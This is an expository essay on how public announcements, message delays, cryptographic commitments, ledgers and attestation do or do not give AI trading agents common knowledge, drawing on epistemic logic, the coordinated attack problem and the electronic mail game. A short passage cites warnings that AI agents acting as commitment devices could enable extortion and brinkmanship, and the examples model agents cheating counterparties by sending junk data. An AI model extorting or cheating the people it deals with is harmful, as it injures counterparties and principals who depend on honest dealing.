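# Public ledgers, cryptographic commitments and verifiable disclosure as sources of common knowledge for AI agents

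## Common knowledge, promises and the devices that might secure them

Common knowledge is the state in which everyone in a group knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis used the idea in 1969 to explain conventions. Economists took it up in the 1970s to study what people can infer from each other's opinions, and computer scientists used it in the 1980s to reason about networks of machines. AI agents are systems built on a trained model that take actions, such as making payments or sending messages, for a person, a firm or another agent. They face the same questions when they trade, negotiate or divide work. Each may need to know what the other is bound to do, and to know that the other knows it too. Signed announcements, blockchains, smart contracts, zero-knowledge proofs and hardware attestation might help, but each certifies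 something specific, usually less than the agents would like to know.

Take a buyer's AI agent that wants a dataset and a seller's AI agent that has one. Each acts for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it trades. They exchange once, at the same moment, and each can perform or cheat: the buyer can send good money or a payment that will bounce, the seller can send the dataset or a file of junk. ("The buyer" and "the seller" are the two agents from here on.) The payoffs, with the buyer's first, are:

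| | Seller performs | Seller cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer performs | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the seller performs, the buyer gets 5 by cheating and 3 by performing. If the seller cheats, the buyer gets 1 by cheating and 0 by performing. The buyer therefore does better by cheating either way. The seller faces the same payoffs, so both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by performing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the name for any game in which a player's outcomes rank in this order, from best to worst: cheating alone, mutual performance, mutual cheating and performing alone.

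### What counts as common knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define knowledge for networks of processors in a way that suits AI agents well, because it makes no claim about minds. A processor knows a fact φ if φ is true in every situation consistent with the processor's own record, which might consist of everything it started with and every message and event since. It need not be aware of φ or compute anything, so an agent counts as knowing a clause in its input that it has not read. It cannot know a falsehood, though it can believe one. Halpern and Moses concede that the definition should take a processor's computing power into account where knowledge has to match what the processor can do.

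Write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ". This is mutual knowledge, and it leaves open what the members know of each other. Applying E twice gives E²φ, "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and common knowledge, written C, is the whole series:

$$C\varphi \equiv E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

Mutual knowledge can stop at the first level. Halpern and Moses take a group of children, two of whom, Alice and Bob, have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees every forehead except its own. Let φ be "at least one child is muddy". Every child sees a muddy child, so Eφ holds. But Alice sees mud only on Bob, and for all she knows her own forehead is clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. So Alice does not know that Bob knows φ, and E²φ fails. The trading agents can easily end up in the same position. If a marketplace tells each of them privately that it fines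 non-delivery, both know about the fine, but neither has a record showing that the other knows.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives a way to check every level at once. Two situations are linked if some member of the group cannot tell them apart, and a fact is common knowledge if it is true in every situation that a chain of links can reach from the actual one. The children do not have common knowledge that someone is muddy, because two links lead to a situation where nobody is. Alice cannot rule out that only Bob is muddy, and if only Bob were muddy, he could not rule out that nobody is.

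The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) credits Lewis's book *Convention* with the first full philosophical analysis, but notes that Friedell had a mathematical one two years earlier. Lewis's version is looser than Aumann's because it requires only reason to believe, not knowledge. As Vromen (2023) explains in *Reasoning with reasons*, Lewis required some state of affairs, such as an open announcement, that everyone has reason to believe in. It must indicate to everyone that everyone has this reason, and it must also indicate φ. Lewis later called the name "common knowledge" unfortunate, since nothing guarantees that φ is true. This matters for promises because a seller's public boast about the quality of its data could meet all of Lewis's conditions and be false.

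An infinite series is awkward to work with, and Halpern and Moses also give a finite form, known as the fixed-point form:

$$C\varphi \equiv E(\varphi \wedge C\varphi)$$

In words, φ is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both φ and that φ is common knowledge. The equation has more than one solution (a contradiction also satisfies it), so common knowledge is defined as the greatest solution, meaning the least demanding condition that fits. It follows that if an event cannot happen without everyone in the group knowing that it has happened, then it is common knowledge whenever it happens. For example, when two people watch a lamp go out and see each other watching, it is common knowledge between them that the lamp went out. Computers that exchange messages over a network mostly don't meet this condition, because messages can be delayed or lost, so they have to rely on weaker forms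 of common knowledge.

### Why knowing the rules does not stop the cheating

The argument for cheating still holds if the buyer and the seller have common knowledge of the payoffs and of the fact that each goes for the higher payoff. It uses only the agent's own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its entry on the dilemma, and doesn't depend on what the other side knows. More generally, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) says that some failures of cooperation come from missing information and others from the inability to make credible promises or threats, and that no amount of extra understanding or talk will help in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

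Taking turns does not make the trade work either. If the buyer pays first, the seller gets 5 by sending junk and 3 by delivering, so it sends junk. A buyer that knows the seller's payoffs therefore expects 0 from paying, and cheats to get 1. Hume described the same problem in 1740 with two farmers whose corn ripens at different times, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in its entry on common knowledge. The farmer with the later crop can see that her neighbour will have no reason to help her once she has helped him. Neither helps the other, and part of both harvests rots. Repeated dealing changes the payoffs, since an agent that cheats today may lose later trades, but that does not much help agents that meet only once.

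### When a promise helps

The seller needs to make a strategic commitment, which is a restriction that an agent places on its own future actions, or a penalty it attaches to them, to influence others. Dafoe and colleagues call the device behind such a commitment "hard" if it removes options and "soft" if it only changes incentives.

With a soft commitment, the seller puts up a deposit *d* and loses it if it cheats. Cheating now pays the seller 5 − *d* if the buyer performs and 1 − *d* if the buyer cheats, so with any deposit above 2 the seller does better by performing in both cases. The buyer can work this out too, and its best reply is to cheat and take 5. The seller then gets 0, less than the 1 it would have had with no deposit.

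A conditional promise does better. If a device makes the seller perform exactly when the buyer performs, the buyer chooses between payoffs of 3 and 1, and so performs. Dafoe and colleagues give this as the solution to the dilemma, but add that conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct than unconditional ones. In the data trade, the device would have to take account of the buyer's move before settling the seller's. A deposit above 2 from each agent would also work, but neither wants to be the only one with a deposit lodged, so the arrangement has to take effect only once both have agreed to it, as a legal contract does.

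The conditional promise also works only if the buyer knows about it. A buyer that doesn't will still act on the original payoff table and cheat, so both end up with 1 and the seller has limited its own choices for no gain. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) illustrates this with a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he is telling the truth when he refuses to go higher, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But Schelling calls the bet "a needless surrender of flexibility" if the seller cannot see and understand it.

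Timing can prevent a deal even between parties who understand each other's methods perfectly. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where a letter binds its writer once signed but the other person learns of it only when it arrives. Each may sign without knowing what the other has already signed, and if their prices do not meet, there is no sale.

An AI agent could itself be the commitment device. Schelling observed that a principal can gain bargaining power by sending an agent with instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, as long as the other side can see the instructions and how rigid they are. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could do this and act on quite complex conditions, which ordinary contracts handle badly. It also warns that the same ability could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and make it impossible to reverse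 course when the stakes are high. Schelling's house buyer is a mild case, since he used his bet to take all of the available gain for himself.

### Three propositions about one promise

Say that the seller posts this message: "I will deliver the full dataset within an hour of payment." The buyer might want to know any of the following:

1. The seller made the statement.
2. Someone or something will enforce the statement.
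3. The seller intends to act on the statement.

None of these implies another. A seller can sign a promise that no court or program will ever enforce, and a marketplace can impose delivery rules on a seller that has promised nothing. An honest seller may fully intend to deliver without having said so or put up a deposit. A seller that plans to send junk may have put up a deposit, in which case the buyer receives the deposit but not the data.

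A claim of enforcement is incomplete unless it specifies who or what acts, on what evidence, and with what result. In Schelling's example, the bet was real and everyone knew of it, but it would still fail to bind the buyer because the owner of the house could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from it. An agent's intention, meaning what it is in fact disposed to do whether or not it has said so, is even harder to establish from outside.

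Common knowledge does not close these gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states as a proposition that if φ is common knowledge, then so is everything φ implies. But "the seller signed this promise" does not imply "the seller will deliver", so the two agents can have common knowledge of the signature while the buyer has no idea whether the data will come.

Writers on the subject often don't distinguish enforcement from intention. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that the one making it will follow through. The buyer could believe this because a program controls the seller's deposit, or because the buyer trusts the seller. The deposit is unreliable security if the program has a bug or the sum is too small. The buyer may also have misjudged the seller, or the seller's principal may have since given the seller new instructions.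 These problems require different checks, so the buyer needs to know whether it is relying on the deposit or on the seller.

### Two meanings of "commitment", and the devices themselves

The word "commitment" has another technical sense, which has little to do with promising. A cryptographic commitment is a published code that fixes a hidden value, which its owner can later reveal and others can then check. If the seller commits in this sense to a minimum price of 40, it cannot later pretend that the figure was 60, but it can still refuse to sell at 40 or to reveal the figure at all. A strategic commitment concerns future conduct and may involve no cryptography, as with the bet on the house. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) describes cryptographic schemes as a popular way of giving agents "commitment power" in the strategic sense. It also examines whether the credible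 commitments that much research on cooperative AI assumes are realistic, given the security properties of the devices that would have to provide them.

In the data trade, the main devices would do the following jobs:

- A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It ties the seller's promise to the seller's key.
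- A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice find two files that share one. If the seller publishes the fingerprint of its dataset before the sale, the buyer can check that the file it receives is the same one.
- A ledger is an append-only list of records of which many computers keep matching copies; a blockchain is the best-known kind. The seller can post its signed promise there for the buyer to read.
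- A smart contract is a program stored on a ledger that holds assets and moves them by fixed rules. It could hold both deposits and pay them out, but for facts about the outside world it needs an oracle, a source that reports them to it.
- A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The seller could use one to prove that the file with the published fingerprint has a million rows, without showing any of them.
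- An attestation is a signed report by a hardware chip saying which software it is running. It could tell the buyer which program the seller's agent runs on.

Many older commitment devices, such as legal contracts and public announcements, depend on physical action or social norms. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) expects software devices such as smart contracts to be more fruitful for AI agents in the short term, and says they are limited mainly by the types of transaction a blockchain can carry out. A blockchain can carry out only part of the data trade. A smart contract can hold the buyer's payment and compare a file's fingerprint with the one the seller published, but it cannot by itself determine whether the data are any good.

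## When a public announcement creates common knowledge

The simplest way to give two agents common knowledge of a fact is to announce it publicly, which means telling both at once so that each sees the other hear it. In 1989, Plaza introduced public announcement logic, which is used to derive what the members of a group know after such an announcement.

### Announcing as deleting worlds

The logic starts from a set of possible worlds, or ways things might be, and records which worlds each agent cannot tell apart. As before, an agent knows a fact if it is true in every world that the agent cannot tell from the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) describes a public announcement of φ as deleting every world in which φ is false and changing nothing else. The formula [φ]ψ means that if φ is true, then ψ is true after the announcement.

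Let p be the fact that the seller's deposit is in place. The seller knows whether it is, and the buyer does not. Two worlds are enough to describe this:

| World | Deposit in place (p)? | Worlds the seller considers possible | Worlds the buyer considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | yes | w | w and v |
| v | no | v | w and v |

The actual world is w. The seller knows p there, but the buyer does not, because it cannot rule out v, where p is false. The marketplace then announces p to both agents, which eliminates v. Only w remains possible for either agent, so both know p. Since both know p in every remaining world, both also know that both know p. The same step gives every higher level of knowledge, so the deposit is now common knowledge.

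The argument works for any plain fact, meaning one that is not about what somebody knows. Deleting worlds does not change plain facts in the remaining worlds, so p is true in all of them after the announcement. The encyclopedia states this as a theorem and extends it to every successful formula. A formula is successful if, whenever it is true, it remains true after it is publicly announced.

Van Ditmarsch and Kooi showed in *The Secret of My Success* (2006) that the successful formulas are exactly those that always become common knowledge when truthfully announced. In symbols, [φ]φ is valid, meaning true in every world of every model, exactly when [φ]Cφ is, where C stands for common knowledge. Suppose that [φ]φ is valid and that someone truthfully announces φ. The worlds that remain are those in which φ was true, and by validity φ is still true in each of them. No chain of links between worlds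 can then lead to one where φ is false, so φ is common knowledge. Conversely, whatever is common knowledge is true, so if announcing φ always makes it common knowledge, φ always stays true.

The proof needs φ to stay true in all the remaining worlds, not only in the actual one. Suppose the seller's dataset is complete and an auditor has checked it, but the buyer knows neither fact. The buyer considers three worlds possible: complete and audited, complete but not audited, and neither. The marketplace announces, "The dataset is complete, and either an auditor has checked it or the buyer does not know that it is complete." This is true in the first two worlds, so the buyer rules out only the third and now knows that the dataset is complete. The announcement has therefore become false in the unaudited world, but it is still true in the audited one because of the audit. The buyer cannot tell which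 of the two worlds it is in, so it does not know that the announcement is still true, even though it is.

### "It is true and you do not know it"

The standard failure is the Moore sentence, "p is true and you do not know it". It is named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who pointed out that it is absurd to assert "p, but I do not believe p". In the two-world model, suppose the marketplace announces, "The deposit is in place and the buyer does not know it." The sentence is true in w and false in v, so the announcement eliminates v. The buyer then knows that the deposit is in place, which makes the sentence false. *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic* (Holliday and Icard, 2010) quotes Hintikka's 1962 remark that saying such a thing "has the effect of making what is being said false".

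Announcing a Moore sentence, "p is true and you don't know it", is useful because p becomes common knowledge. But the whole sentence can't become common knowledge, because nobody can know it after hearing it. Logicians call such sentences self-refuting. *Bimodal logics with contingency and accident* (2018) shows from the axioms alone that the negation, "either p is false or you know it", is successful.

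An agent produces a Moore sentence whenever it tells others a fact and adds that they don't know it. For example, "The reserve price is 40 and no other bidder knows it" becomes false once the other bidders read it.

### Which statements are successful

Holliday and Icard call a formula universal if it uses only plain facts, their negations, "and", "or" and "knows". "The deposit is in place and the seller knows it" is an example. Every universal formula is successful, meaning that it stays true after it is truthfully announced, because an announcement only removes possible worlds and so can't introduce a counterexample. Claims of ignorance are riskier, because they are true only if the fact is false in some possible world, and the announcement may remove that world.

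Some claims of ignorance are still successful, such as "The buyer does not know p". The statement p is also successful, but joining the two with "and" gives the Moore sentence, which is not. Holliday and Icard show that "or", "not" and "if" can also turn successful formulas into unsuccessful ones. An agent therefore cannot confirm that a long statement is successful by checking each clause separately.

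With a single listener that always knows what it does and does not know, all failures have the same source. Holliday and Icard prove that every unsuccessful formula is then a Moore sentence in disguise, or contains one. With several listeners, new failures appear. Saraf and Sourabh (2012), in *Characterizing Successful Formulas*, give the example "a knows that b considers p possible", which contains no "and" at all. Let p be the fact that a rival dataset is about to come out, and take four worlds:

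| World | Rival dataset coming (p)? | Seller cannot tell it from | Buyer cannot tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2 | no other world |
| 2 | no | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | yes | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | no | 3 | no other world |

"The seller knows that the buyer considers p possible" is true in worlds 1 and 2. In world 1 the buyer knows p, and in world 2 the buyer cannot rule out world 3, where p is true. The statement is false in worlds 3 and 4, because in both the seller cannot rule out world 4, where the buyer knows that p is false. Announcing the statement eliminates worlds 3 and 4. In world 2 the buyer considered p possible only because of world 3, so it now knows that p is false. The seller cannot tell worlds 1 and 2 apart, so the statement is now false in both. Saraf and Sourabh classified some families of formulas and left the general case for several agents open.

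Testing whether a formula is successful is coNP-complete for one agent and PSPACE-complete for several, according to Holliday and Icard, and every known method for problems this hard can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the formula. The proof for one agent, which they credit to van Benthem, uses the same form as the audit announcement. If p is a fact that χ does not mention, then "p, and either χ or you do not know p" is successful exactly when χ is valid, so a test for success would also be a test for logical truth. These results apply to guaranteeing success whatever the listeners know. An agent with an explicit, finite list of worlds has a much easier job, since checking a formula of this logic in one given model takes only polynomial time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

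### Saying it again

Announcing a successful formula a second time changes nothing, because the first announcement leaves no world in which the formula is false. *Properties of Public Announcements as Operators* (Yamada, 2026) proves that a formula is successful exactly when a second announcement of it never changes anything.

Other statements can give people new information each time they are announced, for several rounds. In a version of the muddy foreheads example with three children, all muddy, the father has just told them that at least one of them is muddy. The statement "No child knows whether it is muddy" is then true, and announcing it rules out the worlds with only one muddy child. The statement is still true after that, and a second announcement rules out the worlds with only two. Every child now knows that it is muddy, so a third announcement would be false.

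Some statements can never be common knowledge. Yamada shows that, on the usual assumptions about knowledge, these are exactly the statements φ that are equivalent to "φ, and φ is not common knowledge". They are also exactly the statements whose repeated announcement eventually deletes every world of any finite model, so in a finite model nobody can truthfully keep repeating them forever. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, gives the matching result for one agent, in which a statement is unknowable exactly when it is equivalent to "φ, and the agent does not know φ".

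The number of rounds depends on how many agents are listening. For one agent and a statement that mentions *k* plain facts, at most 2ᵏ announcements can have any effect. There is no such limit for two or more agents. In *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements*, Yamada (2026) constructs a single statement that can take any number of rounds, depending on the model. Yamada also shows that in an infinite model, a statement that can never be both true and commonly believed may stay true through every finite number of repetitions. A protocol in which agents repeat a message until it becomes common knowledge could therefore run forever.

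Agents cannot take back a public announcement, because no later announcement restores the possible worlds it deleted. If a seller publicly withdraws an offer, the withdrawal becomes a second piece of common knowledge, and both sides still know that the seller once made the offer.

### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

All of this assumes that the announcement is true and that everyone trusts it, receives it, and sees the others receive it.

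**Truth.** *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2016) studies a logic in which announcements can be false. An announcement leaves every world in the model, but each listener stops considering possible any world in which the statement is false, even if that world is the actual one. Suppose the marketplace announces that the deposit is in place when the transfer has in fact failed, and neither agent knows this. Both now consider only w possible, although they are in v. Each believes that the deposit is there, believes that the other believes it, and so on. They have common belief in a falsehood, and nothing in their own records distinguishes it from common knowledge. The logic handles better-informed listeners badly, because a seller that knew about the failed transfer would have no possible world left and its beliefs would become inconsistent.

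False announcements can also make themselves true. Ågotnes and colleagues give the example "p is true or you believe p". Suppose the deposit is missing, the buyer does not believe it is in place, and the marketplace announces, "Either the deposit is in place or the buyer believes it is." If the buyer accepts this and is aware that it has no such belief, it concludes that the deposit is in place. The announcement is now true because the buyer believes the deposit is in place, even though it is still missing.

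At 1:07 pm on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of two explosions in the White House and an injury to President Obama. Within two minutes the S&P 500 fell by 0.95 per cent, or $136.5 billion, and one trader blamed programs that read the news and trade by fixed rules. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (Jiang, Naumov and Zhang, 2025) uses the case to distinguish what a source published from what a reader concludes.

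Jiang and colleagues consider three possible worlds. In the first the account reports a wedding, in the second it falsely reports explosions, and in the third it truthfully reports them. Once the report of explosions is public, everyone rules out the first world. A reader that trusts the account also rules out the second and believes in the explosions, while a reader that doesn't trust it still considers both the second and third possible. Both readers know what the account published. Common belief in the explosions requires more than each reader trusting the account. If the buyer cannot tell whether the seller trusts it, the buyer does not know what the seller now believes, and the series of beliefs about beliefs stops at the second level. Jiang and colleagues also point out that readers may trust an untrustworthy source or distrust a trustworthy one.

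In the basic logic, announcements come from outside the group. When agent a in the group announces φ, the usual method is to treat this as an announcement of "a knows φ". For unsigned messages, which fit neither pattern, *Anonymous Public Announcements* (Ågotnes, Galimullin and colleagues, 2025) pairs each world with each agent that might have written the message, and keeps the pairs in which that agent knew φ. It then becomes common knowledge that someone truthfully announced φ. Announcing "someone knows φ" would have a different effect, because the author of an anonymous message knows who wrote it.

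Background knowledge can reveal who wrote an anonymous message, for instance if the buyer knows that only one seller could have had the information. With two agents there is no anonymity, since each knows whether it wrote the message, and Ågotnes and colleagues require at least three possible authors. A digital signature on a promise to deliver would identify the seller who made it. If the promise is unsigned and the market has three sellers, it becomes common knowledge that one of them has promised to deliver, but the buyer cannot tell which one to hold to it.

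**Receiving the message, and seeing others receive it.** An agent that receives nothing learns nothing, so common knowledge fails at the first level. The case where everyone knows the fact but not who else has heard it calls for a richer tool, the action model, which records which events each agent can tell apart. Go back to the two-world model, in which the deposit is in place and only the seller knows it. The marketplace may send the buyer a private message saying so, and the seller cannot see whether it does. If it never sends a false message, there are now three worlds:

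| World | Deposit in place? | Message sent? | Seller cannot tell it from | Buyer cannot tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 2 | no other world |
| 2 | yes | no | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | no | no | no other world | 2 |

If world 1 is the actual one, both agents know that the deposit is in place. But the seller cannot rule out world 2, in which the buyer does not know this, so the seller does not know that the buyer knows. The agents therefore have mutual knowledge but not common knowledge. The private message left them with three possible worlds, one more than they started with, whereas a public announcement of the same fact would have left only one. Messages that arrive late or not at all cause similar problems.

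### What a posted promise makes common knowledge

Suppose the seller posts a promise to deliver within an hour of payment, and both agents see the post and see each other reading it. It is a plain fact that the seller posted the promise, so by the theorem this becomes common knowledge. The post removes the worlds in which the seller promised nothing, but leaves one in which it will keep the promise and one in which it will not. The buyer cannot tell these two worlds apart, so it does not become common knowledge that the seller will deliver.

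The convention of treating agent a's statement of φ as "a knows φ" hides this difference. If we apply it to the promise, we delete every world in which the seller does not know that it will deliver, and the delivery becomes common knowledge just because the seller mentioned it. This is harmless in puzzles where everyone tells the truth, but in a trade it rules out by assumption the possibility the buyer is worried about. For the post to make the delivery common knowledge, the two agents would also need common knowledge that this seller delivers whenever it promises to, which the post alone cannot give them.

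Plans raise a further difficulty. The theorem for plain facts assumes that announcing a fact does not change it, a principle Jiang and colleagues call Atomic Permanence. This holds for the number of rows in a file, which stays the same whoever hears about it. But whether a seller carries out a plan depends on its reasons at the time, and the announcement may have changed them. Suppose a seller intends to sell its data at 40 tomorrow and announces this today. A rival reads the announcement and offers similar data at 30, so the seller decides to keep its data for another market. The seller was sincere, and would have sold at 40 if it had not announced the plan.

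Announcements can also bring about what they describe. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang describe two friends who are each unsure about going to a party. Someone falsely tells each of them that the other is going, so both go. The act of posting an announcement can also have effects that don't depend on its content. In a Chinese legend they also discuss, the general Pang Juan lights a torch to read a carving, "Pang Juan dies under this tree", and the light reveals his position to the enemy troops waiting there. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang don't count this as an announcement that made itself true, because he would have died whatever the carving said.

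One fix is to let the truth of plain facts depend on what is already public. Jiang and colleagues evaluate each fact at a world together with the set of data announced so far. Their simplest example is "nothing has been announced", which an agent can know until the first announcement makes it false. Similarly, "the seller will sell at 40" can be true while the price is private and false in the same world once the price is public.

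A seller's announced plan is therefore reliable only if the seller would still carry it out after everyone has heard it. In the one-off data trade, a bare promise to deliver fails this test because the seller still does better by sending junk once the buyer has believed it and paid, but a promise backed by a large enough deposit passes.

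## What message delays do to common knowledge

Unlike a public announcement, a message sent over a network doesn't reach everyone at once. Halpern and Moses showed that this can stop agents from ever gaining common knowledge of anything new, even if every message arrives.

### Everyone has to learn it at the same instant

The argument starts from the fixed-point form, which implies that when φ is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is. Suppose φ is not common knowledge between the buyer and the seller at noon but becomes so just after, and the buyer's record does not change in between. An agent's knowledge depends only on its record, so the buyer knows the same things at both times. Just after noon it knows that φ is common knowledge, so it must have known this at noon too. But an agent can only know what is true, so φ was already common knowledge at noon, which contradicts the assumption.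 The same argument applies to the seller. When a fact becomes common knowledge, every agent's record must therefore change at the same instant.

### The coordinated attack

Halpern and Moses apply this to a problem Gray posed in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops above an enemy in the valley. They win if they attack together, and a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour and may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

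General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know this, so A waits for B to confirm. B's confirmation also arrives, but B can't tell that it has and knows that A won't attack without it, so B waits for A to confirm the confirmation. This continues indefinitely, and the generals never attack even though every message arrives.

A cleverer exchange of messages would not help. With no deliveries, B never hears of the plan. Now suppose *k* deliveries are never enough but some plan works with *k* + 1. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals attack together or not at all, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The plan therefore works with *k* deliveries, which contradicts the assumption.

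The generals want the same outcome and neither gains by cheating, so this obstacle is separate from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Halpern and Moses show more generally that, on a network that can lose any message, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have done so with no messages delivered. For example, agents who share a clock need no messages for it to become common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. The result also holds if every message arrives but there is no limit on how long it may take.

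### A message that takes one or two seconds

Even a firm limit on the delay is not enough to create common knowledge. An example from Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), *Common Knowledge, Regained*, fits the data trade. The seller sends the buyer its price, and both know the message will take either one or two seconds. The message does not include the time it was sent, and the buyer has no other way to find it out.

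The seller has to allow for a slow message, so it knows that the buyer has the price only after two seconds. The buyer has to allow for a fast one, sent just a second before it arrived, so it must wait another second to be sure that the seller's two seconds are up. The seller, again allowing for a slow message, knows that the buyer has finished waiting only three seconds after sending. The pattern continues:

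| Seconds after sending | What the seller has just come to know |
|---|---|
| 2 | The buyer knows the price |
| 3 | The buyer knows that the seller knows that the buyer knows the price |
| 4 | The buyer knows that the seller knows what is in the row above |

Each further row takes another second, the difference between the fastest and slowest delivery, so the agents never complete the series. If that difference were a millisecond, the seller would gain a thousand rows a second but still never finish. If every message took exactly two seconds, and both agents knew this, the price would be common knowledge after two seconds. The same would be true if the agents had perfectly matching clocks and the seller included the sending time in the message.

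Ben-Zvi and Moses, in *On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication*, study networks with a shared clock and a known limit on each link's delay. Agents in these networks can gain common knowledge without a broadcast, through separate messages or even through silence, since an agent that has heard nothing by the limit knows that the other sent nothing. If two agents tell each other everything they know at every step, then *d* steps after an event, *d* + 1 levels of "everyone knows it happened" imply common knowledge, so the agents don't need the whole infinite series.

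Real clocks never match perfectly. Halpern and Moses prove that if agents are at all uncertain about timing, they cannot gain any common knowledge they did not start with. Strictly speaking, this is true of people as well, because the children in the muddy children puzzle each take in their father's words at a slightly different moment. Public announcement logic avoids the problem by treating an announcement as a single step for all listeners.

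### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) describes a case where an agent would be mistaken to ignore the levels of knowledge it lacks, even if it has a thousand. Suppose a buyer and a seller must each choose between an old payment system and a new one. Both should use the old one on ordinary days and the new one on outage days. An agent that uses the new system while the other uses the old one loses 4. The probabilities below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. The payoffs, listed with the seller's first, are illustrative numbers that fit Rubinstein's conditions.

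| Seller's and buyer's choices | Ordinary day (probability 0.51) | Outage day (probability 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| Old, old | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Old, new | 0, −4 | 0, −4 |
| New, old | −4, 0 | −4, 0 |
| New, new | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only the seller learns what kind of day it is. On an outage day, its computer automatically sends the buyer a message. The buyer's computer confirms receipt, the seller's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. The network loses each message with a small probability ε, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each agent then sees how many messages its own computer sent and makes its choice.

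Assume that the seller chooses the old system on an ordinary day, when that is never the worse choice. The rest follows by induction:

1. A buyer that has received nothing considers two cases. Either it is an ordinary day (probability 0.51), or it is an outage day and the network lost the first message (probability 0.49ε). The first is far more likely, and in that case the seller chooses the old system, so the buyer does too.
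2. A seller that has sent one message and received no confirmation also considers two cases. Either the network lost the message (probability ε), or it lost the confirmation (probability (1 − ε)ε). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case the buyer has received nothing and chooses the old system. Switching to the new system therefore gives the seller less than ½ × (−4) + ½ × 2 = −1 on average, and staying with the old one gives it 0.
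3. A buyer whose first confirmation has gone unanswered is in the same position. It is slightly more likely that the network lost this confirmation than that it lost the reply, and if so the seller is at step 2 and chooses the old system.

The same reasoning applies at every later stage, so neither agent ever switches, however many messages get through. Both know it is an outage day, but they still get 0 each. If the outage were common knowledge, they could switch together and get 2 each, since neither would gain by going back to the old system alone. *Faulty Communication* shows that the result still holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players, and that it may hold when players can choose whether to communicate.

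The confirmations cause the failure. If the seller's computer sends one message and the buyer's computer never replies, the seller expects 2(1 − ε) − 4ε = 2 − 6ε from switching on an outage day, which is more than 0 whenever ε is below one third. A buyer that receives the message knows the seller is switching, so it switches too. With a loss rate of 1 per cent, the agents coordinate on 99 per cent of outage days.

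### Common p-belief

The difference between the two versions is easier to see with common p-belief, a weaker form of common knowledge that Monderer and Samet (1989) introduced in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone believes the fact with probability at least p.

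In the version with one message and a 1 per cent loss rate, the event "the message arrived" is 0.99-evident, because whenever it happens, the buyer is certain of it and the seller believes it with probability 0.99. Both agents are then also certain that it is an outage day, so the outage is common 0.99-belief. An agent that expects the other to switch with probability p gains by switching if 2p − 4(1 − p) is above 0, that is, if p is above two thirds.

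With automatic confirmations and the same loss rate, the figure is much lower. Even after a thousand messages, the outage is not common p-belief for any p above about 0.497, which is too low for switching. Any event that could make the outage common p-belief has to exclude ordinary days, so it has to begin at some stage of the exchange. At that stage, one agent cannot tell whether the exchange got that far or stopped one message earlier, and stopping earlier is at least slightly more likely. That agent therefore assigns the event a probability of at most 0.99/1.99, or about 0.497.

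In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), two players can coordinate if a mediator informs both in the same way and messages fail rarely enough.

Some consequences of common knowledge also hold approximately under common p-belief. Aumann proved that two people who start with the same probabilities cannot have common knowledge that they now assign different probabilities to an event. Neeman's *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1993) shows that if their current probabilities are only common p-belief, those probabilities differ by at most 1 − p, or 0.01 when p = 0.99.

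### Weaker forms based on time

Halpern and Moses define three other weak forms by changing "everyone knows" in the fixed-point equation. For example, let E^Δφ mean that everyone knows φ at some moment within a window of length Δ around the present. Δ-common knowledge (they write ε for Δ) is then the greatest solution of:

$$C^{\Delta}\varphi \equiv E^{\Delta}(\varphi \wedge C^{\Delta}\varphi)$$

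The forms need different things from the network and support different joint actions:

| Form | What replaces "everyone knows" | What the network must provide | Joint action it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ-common knowledge | Everyone knows within one window of length Δ | Delivery within a known limit | All act within Δ of each other |
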